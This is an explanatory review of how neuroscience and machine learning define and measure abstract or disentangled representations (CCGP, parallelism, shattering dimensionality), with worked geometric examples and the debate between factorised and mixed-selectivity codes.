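# Disentangled and abstract neural representations: do they enable generalisation to new conditions and fast learning of new tasks?

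## Task variables, separate subspaces and how the geometry is measured

A neural representation is the pattern of activity with which a brain area, or a layer of an artificial neural network, encodes a situation. Two systems can encode the same facts but arrange them differently. For example, the activity that distinguishes a triangle from a circle may be the same for red and blue objects, or depend entirely on the colour. Neuroscientists call a variable such as shape abstract when a population of neurons encodes it in nearly the same way whatever values the other variables take. Machine learning researchers call a representation disentangled when it keeps several variables apart in this way.

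A system that encodes shape the same way for every colour should be able to handle new combinations of shape and colour, and learn a new task about shape from a few examples. Researchers disagree about whether it does. Some regard this kind of encoding as the basis of transfer and fast learning. Others think flexible behaviour depends on representations that mix variables, or that this encoding is dispensable and perhaps a side effect of training. Part of the disagreement is about evidence, but much of it arises because researchers use different definitions and measures, and have different benefits in mind.

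### Where the two terms come from

The machine learning term "disentangled" goes back to work on how networks should encode raw data such as images. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) described how light sources, object shapes, surface materials and the shadows objects cast on one another interact to produce an image. They wanted representations that disentangle these factors because what a learner finds out about one factor mostly holds across many configurations of the others.

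Bengio and colleagues also distinguished disentangling from invariance. An invariant feature discards variation that is irrelevant to the task, but designers seldom know beforehand which variation will be relevant, and one network may serve several tasks. Bengio and colleagues therefore recommended separating as many factors as possible while discarding as little information as is practical.

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, turned the idea into a training method. A variational autoencoder is a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, its latent units, and reconstructs the image from them. During training, a penalty pushes the latent units towards statistical independence, and Higgins and colleagues multiplied this penalty by a factor β greater than 1. Without labels, the network developed single units that each tracked one factor, such as the angle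 from which a chair is viewed or the style of its legs.

The neuroscientific definition of abstraction comes from *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (2020). Bernardi, Benna and colleagues recorded from monkeys that switched between two unsignalled contexts. They rarely found neurons that responded to one variable alone, so they needed a criterion that applied to the whole population. They defined a variable as abstract if a linear decoder trained in some conditions identifies it correctly in others.

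The terminology varies between fields, which can mislead readers. Bengio and colleagues use "abstract" for features that are insensitive to local changes in the input, which is closer to invariance than to what Bernardi and colleagues measure. Vision scientists call object representations "untangled" when a linear decoder can separate one category from the rest, which is a third property. Language model researchers describe nearly the same geometry as Bernardi and colleagues, but call it the linear representation hypothesis. In their standard example, the step from "queen" to "king" runs parallel to the step from "woman" to "man".

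### Points, conditions and readouts

Suppose an experimenter records three neurons, or three units of a network, while the system views an object. Their three activity levels define a point in a space with one axis per unit. In the same way, the activity of a thousand neurons is a point in a space with a thousand axes. A task variable is a feature of the situation that affects what the system should do, here the shape and the colour of the object. A condition is one combination of values, such as "red triangle". Repeated trials of one condition never give exactly the same activity, so each condition produces a small cloud of points around its mean.

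A linear readout multiplies each unit's activity by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. This defines a flat boundary in activity space, with points on one side classified as "triangle" and points on the other as "circle". The test is restricted to linear readouts because, as Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) point out in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, a sufficiently powerful nonlinear readout could memorise the answers. Any encoder that mapped different inputs to different points would then pass, whatever its geometry.

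Let s be +1 for a triangle and −1 for a circle, and let c be +1 for red and −1 for blue. The four conditions can be arranged in the three-unit space in many ways. Three of these arrangements are enough to show what the measures detect.

| Condition | Square: (s, c, 0) | Tetrahedron: (s, c, sc) | Clusters: (s, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red triangle | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Red circle | (−1, 1, 0) | (−1, 1, −1) | (−1, 0, 0) |
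| Blue triangle | (1, −1, 0) | (1, −1, −1) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Blue circle | (−1, −1, 0) | (−1, −1, 1) | (−1, 0, 0) |

In the square, one unit follows shape and another follows colour. The tetrahedron adds a unit that responds to the product of the two, so every condition is equally far from every other. The clusters don't encode colour, so all triangles share one point, and the representation is fully invariant to colour in Bengio and colleagues' sense.

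### Ordinary decoding and cross-condition generalisation

Ordinary decoding trains a readout on some trials from all four conditions and tests it on other trials from the same four. The weights (1, 0, 0) with threshold 0 decode shape in all three arrangements. The weights (0, 1, 0) decode colour in the square and the tetrahedron but not in the clusters. If the noise is small, ordinary decoding does not distinguish the square from the tetrahedron, because accuracy is 100 per cent for both variables in both arrangements.

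Cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP) measures how well a readout performs on conditions that were left out of its training. Suppose a readout for shape is trained only on red objects, with one training point for each shape. If the noise is equal in all directions, the best weights lie along the difference between the two points, and the boundary passes halfway between them.

In the square, the difference between red triangle and red circle is (2, 0, 0), and the threshold is 0. The blue triangle gives a weighted sum of 2 and the blue circle gives −2. The readout therefore classifies both correctly, although it has never been fitted to a blue object.

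In the tetrahedron, the difference is (2, 0, 2), again with threshold 0. The blue triangle, at (1, −1, −1), gives 2 − 2 = 0, and the blue circle, at (−1, −1, 1), gives −2 + 2 = 0. Both points lie on the boundary, so their classification depends on noise and accuracy is 50 per cent. Accuracy is the same when training on blue and testing on red, or when shape and colour exchange roles, so CCGP is at chance even though decoding is perfect.

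Published versions of CCGP differ in how many conditions they hold out for testing. In *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) train a decoder on a single setting of the other variables, test it on all the remaining settings, and average over the choice of training setting. Bernardi and colleagues had eight conditions, four on each side of a variable. In their main analysis, they trained on three from each side, tested on the remaining pair, and averaged over all such choices. Training on more conditions usually raises the score, so CCGP values from different studies may not be directly comparable.

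Moving the conditions to random locations gives CCGP values that scatter around 50 per cent, and some are high by chance. Bernardi and colleagues therefore call a variable abstract only when its CCGP differs significantly from these values.

### The parallelism score

The parallelism score goes to the geometry directly, without training a decoder. For shape, take the vector from circle to triangle among red objects, d(red), and the same vector among blue objects, d(blue). The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

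parallelism = d(red) · d(blue) / ( |d(red)| × |d(blue)| )

In the square, both vectors are (2, 0, 0) and the score is 1. In the tetrahedron, they are (2, 0, 2) and (2, 0, −2), whose dot product is 4 − 4 = 0, so the score is 0. In the clusters, the score for shape is 1, but the vectors for colour have zero length, so the score for colour is undefined.

With d binary variables, each variable has 2^(d−1) difference vectors, one for every setting of the other variables, and its score is the average cosine over all pairs of these vectors. *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks* (Wang, Johnston and Fusi, 2026) then averages these scores over the variables. The paper draws the same contrast with images of handwritten digits, whose two variables are parity (odd or even) and magnitude (small or large). Both variables can be decoded equally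 well whether the four combinations of parity and magnitude form a square or a tetrahedron, but the score is 1 for the square and near 0 for the tetrahedron.

A useful way to see what lowers the score is to write the activity as a sum:

r(s, c) = m + s·a + c·b + sc·e

Here m is the overall mean, a is the shape direction, b is the colour direction and e is the interaction, the part of the activity that depends on the particular combination of shape and colour. Any four points can be written this way, with exactly one choice of m, a, b and e. Changing circle to triangle moves the point by 2a + 2e among red objects and by 2a − 2e among blue ones, so this change depends on colour only when e is nonzero. When e is zero, the activity is the sum of a shape vector and a colour vector, a property called linear factorisation.

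*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) shows that if a, b and e are at right angles, the score for shape is (1 − ν) / (1 + ν), where ν is the squared length of e divided by the squared length of a. If the third unit in the example responds with strength k, the activity is (s, c, k·sc) and ν is k². The score is 1 at k = 0, where the arrangement is the square, 0.6 at k = 0.5, where the square is bent, and 0 at k = 1, where the arrangement is the tetrahedron.

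The score is negative when k is above 1. At k = 2 it is −0.6, and a readout trained on red objects gives systematically wrong answers on blue ones. The original definition by Bernardi and colleagues gives a different score at k = 2. To avoid assuming which conditions belong together, they try every way of pairing conditions across the two sides of a variable and keep the highest average cosine. Pairing each red object with a blue one gives a cosine of 0, so the score is 0 and does not show the reversal.

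### When the two measures disagree

A high parallelism score usually goes with a high CCGP, and Yang and colleagues derive the link. If a shape readout learned from red objects is transferred to blue ones, with noise of standard deviation σ along the readout's direction, its error rate is approximately

Φ( − |d(blue)| × parallelism / 2σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For σ = 0.5 the square gives an error of 2.3 per cent, the bent square with k = 0.5 gives about 9 per cent, and the tetrahedron gives 50 per cent. Transfer therefore degrades gradually as the directions drift apart.

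Yang and colleagues' formula assumes a boundary re-centred on the midpoint of the blue conditions, whereas CCGP keeps the threshold that the readout learned on the red ones. For example, if the red side of the square moves one step to the right and the blue side one step to the left, the red triangle and red circle sit at (2, 1) and (0, 1), and the blue triangle and blue circle at (0, −1) and (−2, −1), ignoring the idle third unit. These points form a parallelogram, so the difference vectors for shape are identical, as are those for colour, and both parallelism scores are 1. The activity also factorises perfectly, with no interaction between shape and colour. But a shape readout trained on red objects puts its boundary at 1 on the first axis, and both blue objects fall on the "circle" side. CCGP for shape is therefore 50 per cent, whereas a re-centred boundary would make it 100 per cent.

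When the shape directions for red and blue objects are parallel, the weights carry over from red to blue. If the shape direction is also orthogonal to the colour direction, changing the colour does not push the point across the shape boundary, so the threshold carries over too. Bernardi and colleagues give the parallelogram as one reason why parallelism does not guarantee CCGP. Another is the trapezoid, in which the directions are parallel but the test conditions lie much closer together than the training conditions, so noise swamps the difference. Elongated noise clouds can also tilt the trained boundary, and the parallelism score does not capture this because it uses only the mean of each condition.

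The two measures can also disagree in the other direction. Alleman and colleagues found networks that differed widely in parallelism but hardly at all in CCGP, particularly when the networks had few outputs. If the noise is low, any positive cosine is enough for perfect transfer, as the bent square shows. CCGP is therefore better for judging what a readout can do, while the parallelism score is better for judging the shape of the representation.

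### Shattering dimensionality

Neither measure shows whether there are groupings of the conditions that a linear readout cannot separate. Four conditions can be split into two equal groups in three ways: by shape, by colour, or by exclusive-or (XOR), which groups red triangles with blue circles and blue triangles with red circles. Shattering dimensionality is the accuracy of linear readouts averaged over all such splits. The eight conditions in the monkey experiment have 35 of these splits.

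No flat boundary separates the XOR groups in the square. A readout fitted to them by least squares has zero weights and 50 per cent accuracy, so the shattering dimensionality, which is the average accuracy over the three splits, is (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3, or 0.83. In the tetrahedron, the third unit alone separates the XOR groups, and the average is 1. In the clusters, a flat boundary can separate the stimuli only by shape.

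| Arrangement | Ordinary decoding, shape / colour | CCGP, shape / colour | Parallelism, shape / colour | Shattering dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 1 / 1 | 0.83 |
| Tetrahedron | 100% / 100% | 50% / 50% | 0 / 0 | 1 |
| Clusters | 100% / 50% | 100% / 50% | 1 / undefined | 0.67 |

The shattering dimensionality indicates how many different responses a linear readout could learn to give. It also distinguishes the square from the clusters, although the two look equally abstract when judged by shape alone. Directions in which activity varies only weakly can also increase it. In the bent square with k = 0.1, the third unit accounts for only half a per cent of the variance, yet a readout can use it to solve the XOR split if the noise is small enough.

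A representation can score high on both scales, at least in small examples. With k = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, a readout trained on all conditions gets the XOR split right 84 per cent of the time, and a shape readout trained only on red shapes is still right about 91 per cent of the time on blue ones. Bernardi and colleagues found a similar result in a network trained to report the parity and magnitude of the digits 1 to 8. Its shattering dimensionality was 0.96, so nearly every split was decodable, but only parity and magnitude had a CCGP above chance.

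### Own units or own directions

"Disentangled" has a strict and a loose sense. In the strict sense, used by Higgins and colleagues, a single latent unit is sensitive to a single factor and relatively insensitive to the others. In the loose sense, each variable needs only its own direction or subspace (a set of directions), which may involve every unit in the population. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) gives an intermediate definition, in which a simple transformation, such as a linear one, should recover each factor, ideally from only a few elements of the representation.

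Rotating the square by 45 degrees shows how the two senses differ. The first unit responds with (s − c)/√2 and the second with (s + c)/√2. The red triangle sits at (0, 1.41), the red circle at (−1.41, 0), the blue triangle at (1.41, 0) and the blue circle at (0, −1.41). Both units respond to both variables, and the effects add up, which neuroscientists call linear mixed selectivity. A shape readout trained on red objects has weights (1.41, 1.41) and threshold 0. It gives 2 for the blue triangle and −2 for the blue circle, as before. CCGP is still 100 per cent, because rotation preserves all distances and angles and the readout's weights can rotate with the points. The parallelism score and the shattering dimensionality do not change either.

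Rotating the square does change the score that Higgins and colleagues devised for disentanglement in the strict sense. Their procedure draws pairs of images that share the value of one factor and differ at random in the others, encodes both images, and averages the absolute difference in each latent unit over many pairs. A linear classifier then has to identify the shared factor from these averages. This is easy in the upright square, because the first unit never differs when the pairs share their shape and the second never differs when they share their colour. In the rotated square, both units differ by 0.71 on average whichever factor the pairs share, so the classifier can only guess. The rotated square is therefore not at all disentangled on this measure, although it is perfectly abstract on that of Bernardi and colleagues.

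The two units of the rotated square are also uncorrelated when all four conditions are equally frequent. Higgins and colleagues warn against confusing independent components with disentangled ones, because methods such as principal component analysis readily produce independent components that do not line up with any factor in the world.

In principle, a linear readout gains nothing when each task variable has its own units (strict disentanglement) rather than just its own direction in activity space (loose disentanglement). Separate units might matter to a learner that prefers to use few units, or to a person trying to interpret the network. Results about separate units therefore do not necessarily apply to separate directions, and finding that variables lack their own units is weak evidence that they lack their own directions.

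### Three different gains

The benefit most often at issue is generalisation to new combinations, such as when a system responds correctly to a blue triangle after meeting blue things and triangles but never the two together. This is appealing because ten variables with five values each give nearly ten million conditions, and no training set covers them all. For binary variables, one very small training set that Uselis and colleagues analyse contains a starting condition plus one condition for each variable, in which only that variable is changed. With ten variables, that is 11 conditions out of 1,024. When the activity factorises, those 11 points determine the location of all the others. In the square, red triangle plus blue circle minus red circle gives (1, −1, 0), which is where the blue triangle lies. In the tetrahedron, the same sum gives (1, −1, 3), which is far from the blue triangle's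 actual location.

CCGP resembles this gain but differs from it because it withholds conditions only from the decoder. The brain may already be familiar with them, or the network trained on them. Bernardi and colleagues treat novelty for the decoder as a good proxy for real novelty, though their monkeys had met every condition many times, and they concede that the assumption may fail. It would fail if the system placed a truly unfamiliar input off the square, because even a flawless readout would then receive the wrong point.

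It is harder to extrapolate to values outside the training range, such as a size larger than any before. The measures above do not test this. When a shape readout trained only on red objects is tested on blue ones, blue is new to the readout, but the two shapes are the same, and the brain or network that supplies the activity has already been exposed to blue. The four points of the square do not determine where a green triangle would be represented.

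Learning a new task from few examples means learning new labels for familiar inputs. Suppose the task is to press a button for triangles. In the square, one labelled red triangle and one labelled red circle are enough to determine the answer for blue objects too, whereas in the tetrahedron they give no information about blue objects. But if the task is to press for red triangles and blue circles, a linear readout from the square fails with any number of examples, while one from the tetrahedron can succeed. Any gain in speed therefore depends on whether the new task follows the variables that the representation has separated.

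### Accompanying, sufficing and being needed

Researchers often write that abstract representations "support" generalisation. *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks* (2022) hypothesises this for human behaviour and uses the parallelism score to measure abstraction. "Support" can mean at least three claims, which require different evidence.

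The weakest claim is that the geometric structure and the performance gain occur together. *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization* (2025) reports an average correlation of 0.73 between trained models' parallelism scores and their accuracy at naming shapes in unfamiliar combinations of shape and colour, and suggests that parallelism may cause the generalisation. However, the experiments changed the training data, for example by adding more colours, and richer data could also have raised both numbers without either causing the other.

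If the structure is sufficient, any system that has it will show the gain. The natural test is to build the structure into a system and look for failures. The parallelogram is already a minor counterexample if the structure is equated with parallelism alone. The claim that the structure is necessary means that no system shows the gain without it. A single system that handles new combinations with a tangled representation would disprove this claim, but would not count against sufficiency.

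Claims that a geometry is necessary also depend on their other assumptions. Uselis and colleagues derive linear factorisation with orthogonal directions as a necessary condition, but they assume linear readouts trained in a standard way and require that retraining on a different valid set of examples leave the predictions unchanged. The result does not cover a network with a nonlinear stage after the representation, unless one counts that stage as part of the encoder and looks for the geometry after it.

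## The view that separate subspaces make transfer and fast learning possible

Researchers who see abstract representations as the basis of transfer and fast learning mostly claim that these representations are sufficient. They argue that once a system encodes each task variable along its own direction, a simple readout can handle new combinations and learn new tasks from a few examples. They don't have to claim that abstract representations are necessary. Bernardi and colleagues, for instance, concede that their monkeys could have inferred a switch of context from a large look-up table of trial sequences, without representing context in an abstract format.

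### Why the number of combinations matters

The number of conditions grows exponentially as variables are added, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. Bernardi and colleagues argue that new situations usually share features with old ones. A brain that describes situations by a few of these shared features does not need to observe every combination of their values.

Johnston and Fusi (2023) illustrate this with berries in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*. Berries of similar shape are likely to have a similar texture whatever their colour, and red berries may taste more like one another than like blue ones, whatever their shape. An animal whose neurons encode colour and shape as a rectangle can use these regularities, because a colour readout learned on one shape also works for another, as in the square.

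Machine learning researchers make a similar case. Bengio and colleagues point out that the factors behind natural inputs tend to change independently, and that only a few change from one moment to the next. *Better Mixing via Deep Representations* (2012) concludes that learning new tasks becomes "substantially easier" on top of a disentangled representation, because disentangling counters the curse of dimensionality. According to *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023), the intuition is that a classifier can use only the factors relevant to its task. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) lists interpretability and robustness as further hoped-for benefits.

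A later paper by Higgins and others, *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018), responds to the poor data efficiency of many leading algorithms. It defines a representation as disentangled if it splits into subspaces and each kind of transformation changes only one of them. When an object grows, for example, activity changes only within the size subspace. *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (2022) notes that this definition does not prescribe a subspace's number of dimensions or its axes. The definition is therefore closer to the neuroscientists' notion of abstraction than to the single-factor units of β-VAE. The same expectation now appears in research on language models. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) applies CCGP and the parallelism score to models with downloadable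 weights.

Bernardi and colleagues also describe a behavioural prediction of this view. Suppose a monkey already knows two contexts with four conditions each, and an experimenter introduces a new cue for each context but shows it with only three of the four conditions. If this learning preserves the geometry of context, the monkey is likely to link the cue to the fourth condition too, and can respond correctly the first time the two appear together. They did not run this experiment, which they expect to be very challenging because it needs many novel situations within a session.

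### From two conditions to all the others

The core of the argument is a short derivation. Let there be k binary variables s1, …, sk, each equal to +1 or −1, and let the activity be a sum with one term per variable:

r = m + s1·a1 + s2·a2 + … + sk·ak

Here m is the mean activity, a1 is the direction that encodes the first variable, a2 the second, and so on. These directions are all at right angles to one another. A learner must read out s1 after training on only two conditions, which differ in s1 and share the values t2, …, tk of the other variables.

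Subtracting one training point from the other cancels everything they share and leaves 2·a1. If the noise is equal in all directions, the best weights lie along this difference, so the learner can use a1 as its weights. Any other pair that differs only in s1 would give the same weights. So far the derivation has used only additivity.

The boundary passes halfway between the two points, at m + t2·a2 + … + tk·ak. The weighted sum at this midpoint is the threshold:

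threshold = a1·m + t2(a1·a2) + … + tk(a1·ak)

Because the directions are at right angles, the products a1·a2, …, a1·ak are all zero. The threshold is then a1·m, whatever values the training pair shared.

For a condition that the learner has never seen, with values s1, …, sk, the weighted sum minus the threshold is:

s1·|a1|² + (s2 − t2)(a1·a2) + … + (sk − tk)(a1·ak)

Only the first term is nonzero, and it has the same sign as s1. The readout therefore classifies all 2^k conditions correctly, and each condition is as far from the boundary as the two training conditions are.

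The same expression shows that small overlaps between directions can add up to a large readout error as the number of variables grows. Suppose six directions have equal length and each has a cosine of 0.12 with every other. If the other five variables were all +1 in training and are all −1 in the test, the score falls by 5 × 2 × 0.12 = 1.2 times |a1|². This is larger than the contribution of s1, so the readout classifies +1 as −1. With only two variables, the score would fall by 0.24 times |a1|², which is too little to cause an error.

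Most readouts train on more than two conditions. Uselis and colleagues prove that the extra conditions do not distort the weights if the learner uses gradient descent with the usual cross-entropy loss. On separable data, this procedure converges to the boundary with the widest margin, whose weights lie along the shortest line between the two classes, where each class includes all weighted averages of its points. Any line from one class to the other consists of 2·a1 plus some combination of the other directions. By Pythagoras' theorem, its squared length is |2·a1|² plus a non-negative quantity. A line between two conditions that differ only in s1 is therefore as short as possible, so one such pair in the training set is enough to produce the right weights.

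Six binary variables give 64 conditions. A set of seven conditions, made up of a starting condition and the six that each change one variable from it, contains a pair differing only in that variable for every variable. Any set of 33 conditions also does. For each variable, the 64 conditions form 32 pairs that differ only in that variable, so 33 conditions must include both members of at least one pair.

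### When the directions are only roughly parallel

Neural activity is noisy and seldom perfectly additive, so the claim also needs a graded version. The formula of Yang and colleagues for moving a shape probe from red objects to blue ones provides it. With α for the parallelism score and u for the vector from the mean of the blue circles to the mean of the blue triangles, it reads:

error ≈ Φ( − ‖u‖·α / 2σ )

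Here ‖u‖ is the length of u, and Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The standard deviation σ measures only the noise along the probe's direction, because noise at right angles to the weights does not affect the weighted sum.

The formula follows from placing the origin midway between the two blue means, so that the triangle mean is u/2 and the circle mean is −u/2. The probe's weights are a unit vector along the red shape direction. The cosine of the angle between this vector and u is α, so the average score is ‖u‖α/2 for blue triangles and −‖u‖α/2 for blue circles. The probe misclassifies a blue triangle when noise lowers its score by more than ‖u‖α/2, which is ‖u‖α/(2σ) standard deviations. By symmetry, the error rate for blue circles is the same.

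If the two blue shapes are four standard deviations apart, ‖u‖ = 4σ and the error is Φ(−2α):

| Parallelism score α | Distance of each mean from the boundary | Error on blue objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2σ | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 1σ | 16% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| −0.5 | 1σ, on the wrong side | 84% |

A stronger signal can make up for poor alignment. With ‖u‖ = 8σ, a parallelism score of 0.5 again gives an error of 2.3 per cent. When α is zero, increasing the signal strength does not help. Yang and colleagues found that the formula was a good approximation of the measured error of a shape classifier in a deep network trained on synthetic data.

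The formula assumes the probe's direction is exact, as it would be with unlimited red examples. With only a few noisy examples, the direction would be inaccurate and the error higher. The result therefore shows how well a distinction transfers once it has been learned, but not how many examples are needed to learn it.

### A million conditions and sixty vectors

The argument for fast learning starts from the fact that an additive representation can need far fewer vectors than there are conditions. If k variables have n values each, there are n^k conditions, but the representation needs only n·k vectors, one for each value of each variable. With six variables of ten values each, 60 vectors are enough to represent a million conditions.

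Slightly fewer than 60 conditions are needed to locate all the others. Adding a fixed vector to all ten colour vectors and subtracting it from all ten shape vectors leaves every sum unchanged, so the data cannot determine the 60 vectors individually. The sums depend only on one baseline and, for each variable, nine differences from it. This gives 1 + k(n − 1) unknown vectors, or 1 + 6 × 9 = 55.

A learner can find all 55 by observing one starting condition and then changing one variable at a time to each of its nine other values. The activity for any other condition equals the activity for the starting condition plus the change observed for each variable that differs from its starting value. Without noise, 55 observations therefore determine the other 999,945 points exactly.

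However, the conditions must be well chosen. A learner who sees all 100,000 conditions in which the object is red learns nothing about the other nine colours. Seeing every value is not enough either. If each colour always comes with its own size, the learner can find only the sum of each colour vector and its size vector, and cannot predict what happens when a familiar colour comes with a different size.

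Uselis and colleagues show that a learner who recovers the vectors can reconstruct all the points, even if the directions are not orthogonal, and then fit readouts to them, as long as linear boundaries can separate the values. They consider this case less relevant in practice, because ordinary training fits a boundary to the examples it has without reconstructing the missing points. That boundary is sure to transfer only if the directions are orthogonal.

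Knowing the locations of 55 conditions also doesn't mean that 55 labels are enough to learn any task, because a yes-or-no label shows only which side of the boundary a point is on. The reduction in labels is clearest when the new task depends on a single variable. Ten labelled conditions that differ only in that variable can then replace a million. The weights that separate them lie within that variable's subspace, so changes in the other variables don't affect the score.

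This works only if a flat boundary can divide the ten values as the task requires. Uselis and colleagues prove that linear readouts for k variables need at least k dimensions, however many values each variable has, and that k can be enough. Six dimensions could therefore be enough for the million conditions, with the values of each variable spaced along a line. But a flat boundary can then separate only high values from low ones. To allow every possible grouping of ten values, a variable needs nine dimensions, or 54 for all six variables. A very compact code still allows transfer, but it limits the tasks that a linear readout can learn.

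The count also covers only values that the system has encountered. Additivity and orthogonality between variables do not constrain how the values of one variable are arranged. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a paper on networks that turn images and instructions into actions, gives the example of a variable t encoded as (t, cos t, sin t). A linear readout recovers t exactly from the first unit, yet the activity follows a helix. Going from t = 0 to t = π moves the activity by (π, −2, 0). Repeating that step would lead to (2π, −3, 0), but t = 2π is encoded as (2π, 1, 0).

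Johnston and Fusi used simulated networks to test the claim about fast learning. Their stimuli had five underlying variables, which a first network scrambled into sparse activity with an effective dimensionality of about 190. A linear readout of this activity, trained on half of the stimulus range, did well on that half but very poorly on the other. A second network took the scrambled activity as input and learned ten classification tasks, each defined by a random flat boundary in the space of the five variables. The representation in its last hidden layer became largely abstract.

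Johnston and Fusi then used small numbers of examples to train new linear classifiers on a task that the second network had not learned. Classifiers that read the network's last hidden layer did nearly as well as classifiers that received the five variables themselves. This was also true when the training examples came from one half of the range and the test examples from the other.

The result agrees with the geometric argument, but the test was favourable to it. The second network had trained on the whole range, so the held-out half was new only to the classifier. The scrambled activity used as the lower benchmark also differed from the abstract layer in both dimensionality and abstraction, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from abstraction alone.

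### What the argument assumes

Besides the geometry, the conclusion requires a linear readout, a new task that depends simply on the encoded variables, and a representation built from the right variables. Small examples show how it fails when any one of these three is missing.

The geometry alone does not guarantee transfer, which also depends on the learner. Take the square, with s for shape and c for colour, and a readout that can multiply the two units' activities. Among red objects c is +1, so the rules "respond to s" and "respond to s times c" give identical answers, and a nonlinear readout trained on red objects may learn either. If it learns the product, it will get every blue object wrong, even though the representation is perfectly abstract. Restricting the learner to linear readouts, or giving it some other preference for simple rules, prevents this, but both are properties of the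 learner, not of the geometry.

**The task must depend simply on the variables.** When a representation is additive, the score of a linear readout is a sum of one number for each variable's value. A task such as XOR, whose answer depends on particular combinations of values, does not fit this form. In an extreme case, Johnston and Fusi divided the range of each of their five variables into two or three segments, giving 32 or 243 chambers, and randomly assigned each chamber to one of two categories. The category of one chamber gives no information about its neighbours, so a learner needs examples from every chamber, and separate subspaces do not reduce the number of examples needed.

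Supporters of the view accept this limit and don't claim that brains should disentangle everything. Bernardi and colleagues point out that the shattering dimensionality of a perfectly factorised representation can fall exponentially as the number of conditions grows. They prefer a distorted square, like the bent square with k = 0.5. Johnston and Fusi likewise regard a compromise between abstract structure and nonlinear distortion as fundamental to the neural code.

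A representation can form a perfect square and still be useless for a task. Suppose the first unit encodes shape, s, and the second encodes the product of shape and colour, sc. The red triangle then lies at (1, 1), the red circle at (−1, −1), the blue triangle at (1, −1) and the blue circle at (−1, 1). These are the four corners of the original square, and both s and sc are perfectly abstract. But the two red objects are at opposite corners, so no straight line separates red from blue. A colour readout trained on triangles has weights (0, 2) and threshold 0, and it misclassifies both circles. Whether a representation counts as disentangled therefore depends on the choice of variables.

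Supporters differ on where the right variables come from. Bengio and colleagues want to extract them from vast amounts of unlabelled data, but *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* explains why this is impossible for arbitrary data sets without supervision or built-in assumptions. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* derives the variables from the transformations that can change one aspect of the world while leaving the others unchanged. For Johnston and Fusi, they come from the tasks an animal or network has to perform, so past tasks must have involved the variables that future tasks will need. After learning only one or two tasks, their network had discarded most other information about the stimuli, and new readouts did badly even on the half of the stimulus range they were trained on.

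## The view that flexible learning needs high-dimensional, mixed representations

Separate subspaces speed up learning only when the new task depends on the encoded variables in a simple way. Researchers who study mixed selectivity consider this benefit too narrow for an animal that can't know which tasks it will face. They argue that a flexible brain needs neurons that respond to combinations of variables, so that a readout can learn almost any rule from the same activity. Some researchers support both positions. Stefano Fusi, for example, co-wrote the paper by Bernardi and colleagues on abstraction and much of the work arguing for mixed selectivity.

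### A rule that no additive code can support

A linear readout can learn a rule only if a flat boundary separates the conditions that require different responses. In the square, no such boundary exists for the XOR rule "press for red triangles and blue circles". The midpoint between the two "press" conditions is (0, 0, 0), and so is the midpoint between the other two. The weighted sum at a midpoint is the average of the sums at its two ends, so separating the pairs would require the sum at (0, 0, 0) to be both above and below the threshold.

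The same holds for any additive representation, because both midpoints equal the mean activity m whatever the shape and colour directions are. Adding any number of neurons with linear mixed selectivity would not help.

In the tetrahedron, the midpoints are (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1), and a simple learning rule finds the boundary. The rule starts with zero weights, adds the activity for each "press" example and subtracts it for each of the others. One pass through the four conditions gives the weights (0, 0, 4), which classify all four correctly with threshold 0. In the square, the same procedure gives weights of (0, 0, 0).

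A neuron can supply the product of shape and colour even if it also responds to each variable separately. Suppose a neuron fires 10 spikes per second for red triangles and 2 for everything else. If s is +1 for triangles and −1 for other shapes, and c is +1 for red and −1 for other colours, its rate is 4 + 2s + 2c + 2sc, so the interaction is as strong as the effect of either variable. A readout that also receives a shape neuron (s) and a colour neuron (c) can weight each of them by −2 and the mixed neuron by 1. The weighted sum is then 4 + 2sc, and a threshold of 4 leaves only 2sc, the XOR signal.

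In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, mice must apply a rule of this kind, combining a remembered cue with a visible one to choose between left and right. The paper reports neurons in posterior cortex that each respond to one combination of the cues, and a relatively small number of these neurons accurately represent the direction of the reward.

### The case from prefrontal neurons

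Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) note that training a monkey on a demanding task engages about 40 per cent of randomly sampled prefrontal neurons. If each neuron had only one job, a monkey could learn only two or three tasks before running out of prefrontal neurons. They conclude that neurons take part in several tasks and behave differently in each. Neuroscience News' *Brain Flexibility* describes the same benefit in the medial prefrontal cortex, where mixed representations let a neuron join different computational groups.

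The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* mentions earlier work from Fusi's laboratory that connects dimensionality with behaviour. Monkeys memorised two objects in order and then had to recognise or recall the sequence. Four possible first objects, three possible second ones and two kinds of test make 24 conditions, which allow 2^24, or about 17 million, yes-or-no rules. An extrapolation from 237 prefrontal neurons suggested that a linear readout could implement nearly all of these rules. With simulated neurons that each encoded one aspect of the task, it could implement fewer than 2^8, or 256.

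When the monkeys made mistakes, a decoder could still identify both objects, but the dimensionality was lower. Removing the nonlinear part of each neuron's response from the analysis eliminated this difference. The result links interactions between variables to correct performance, although a lapse of attention could have weakened the interactions and separately caused the errors.

Other recordings suggest that nonlinear mixing is weaker. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* reports only a limited amount in either area. This may still be compatible with high dimensionality, because small nonlinear components in many neurons can add up across a population, as Bernardi and colleagues point out.

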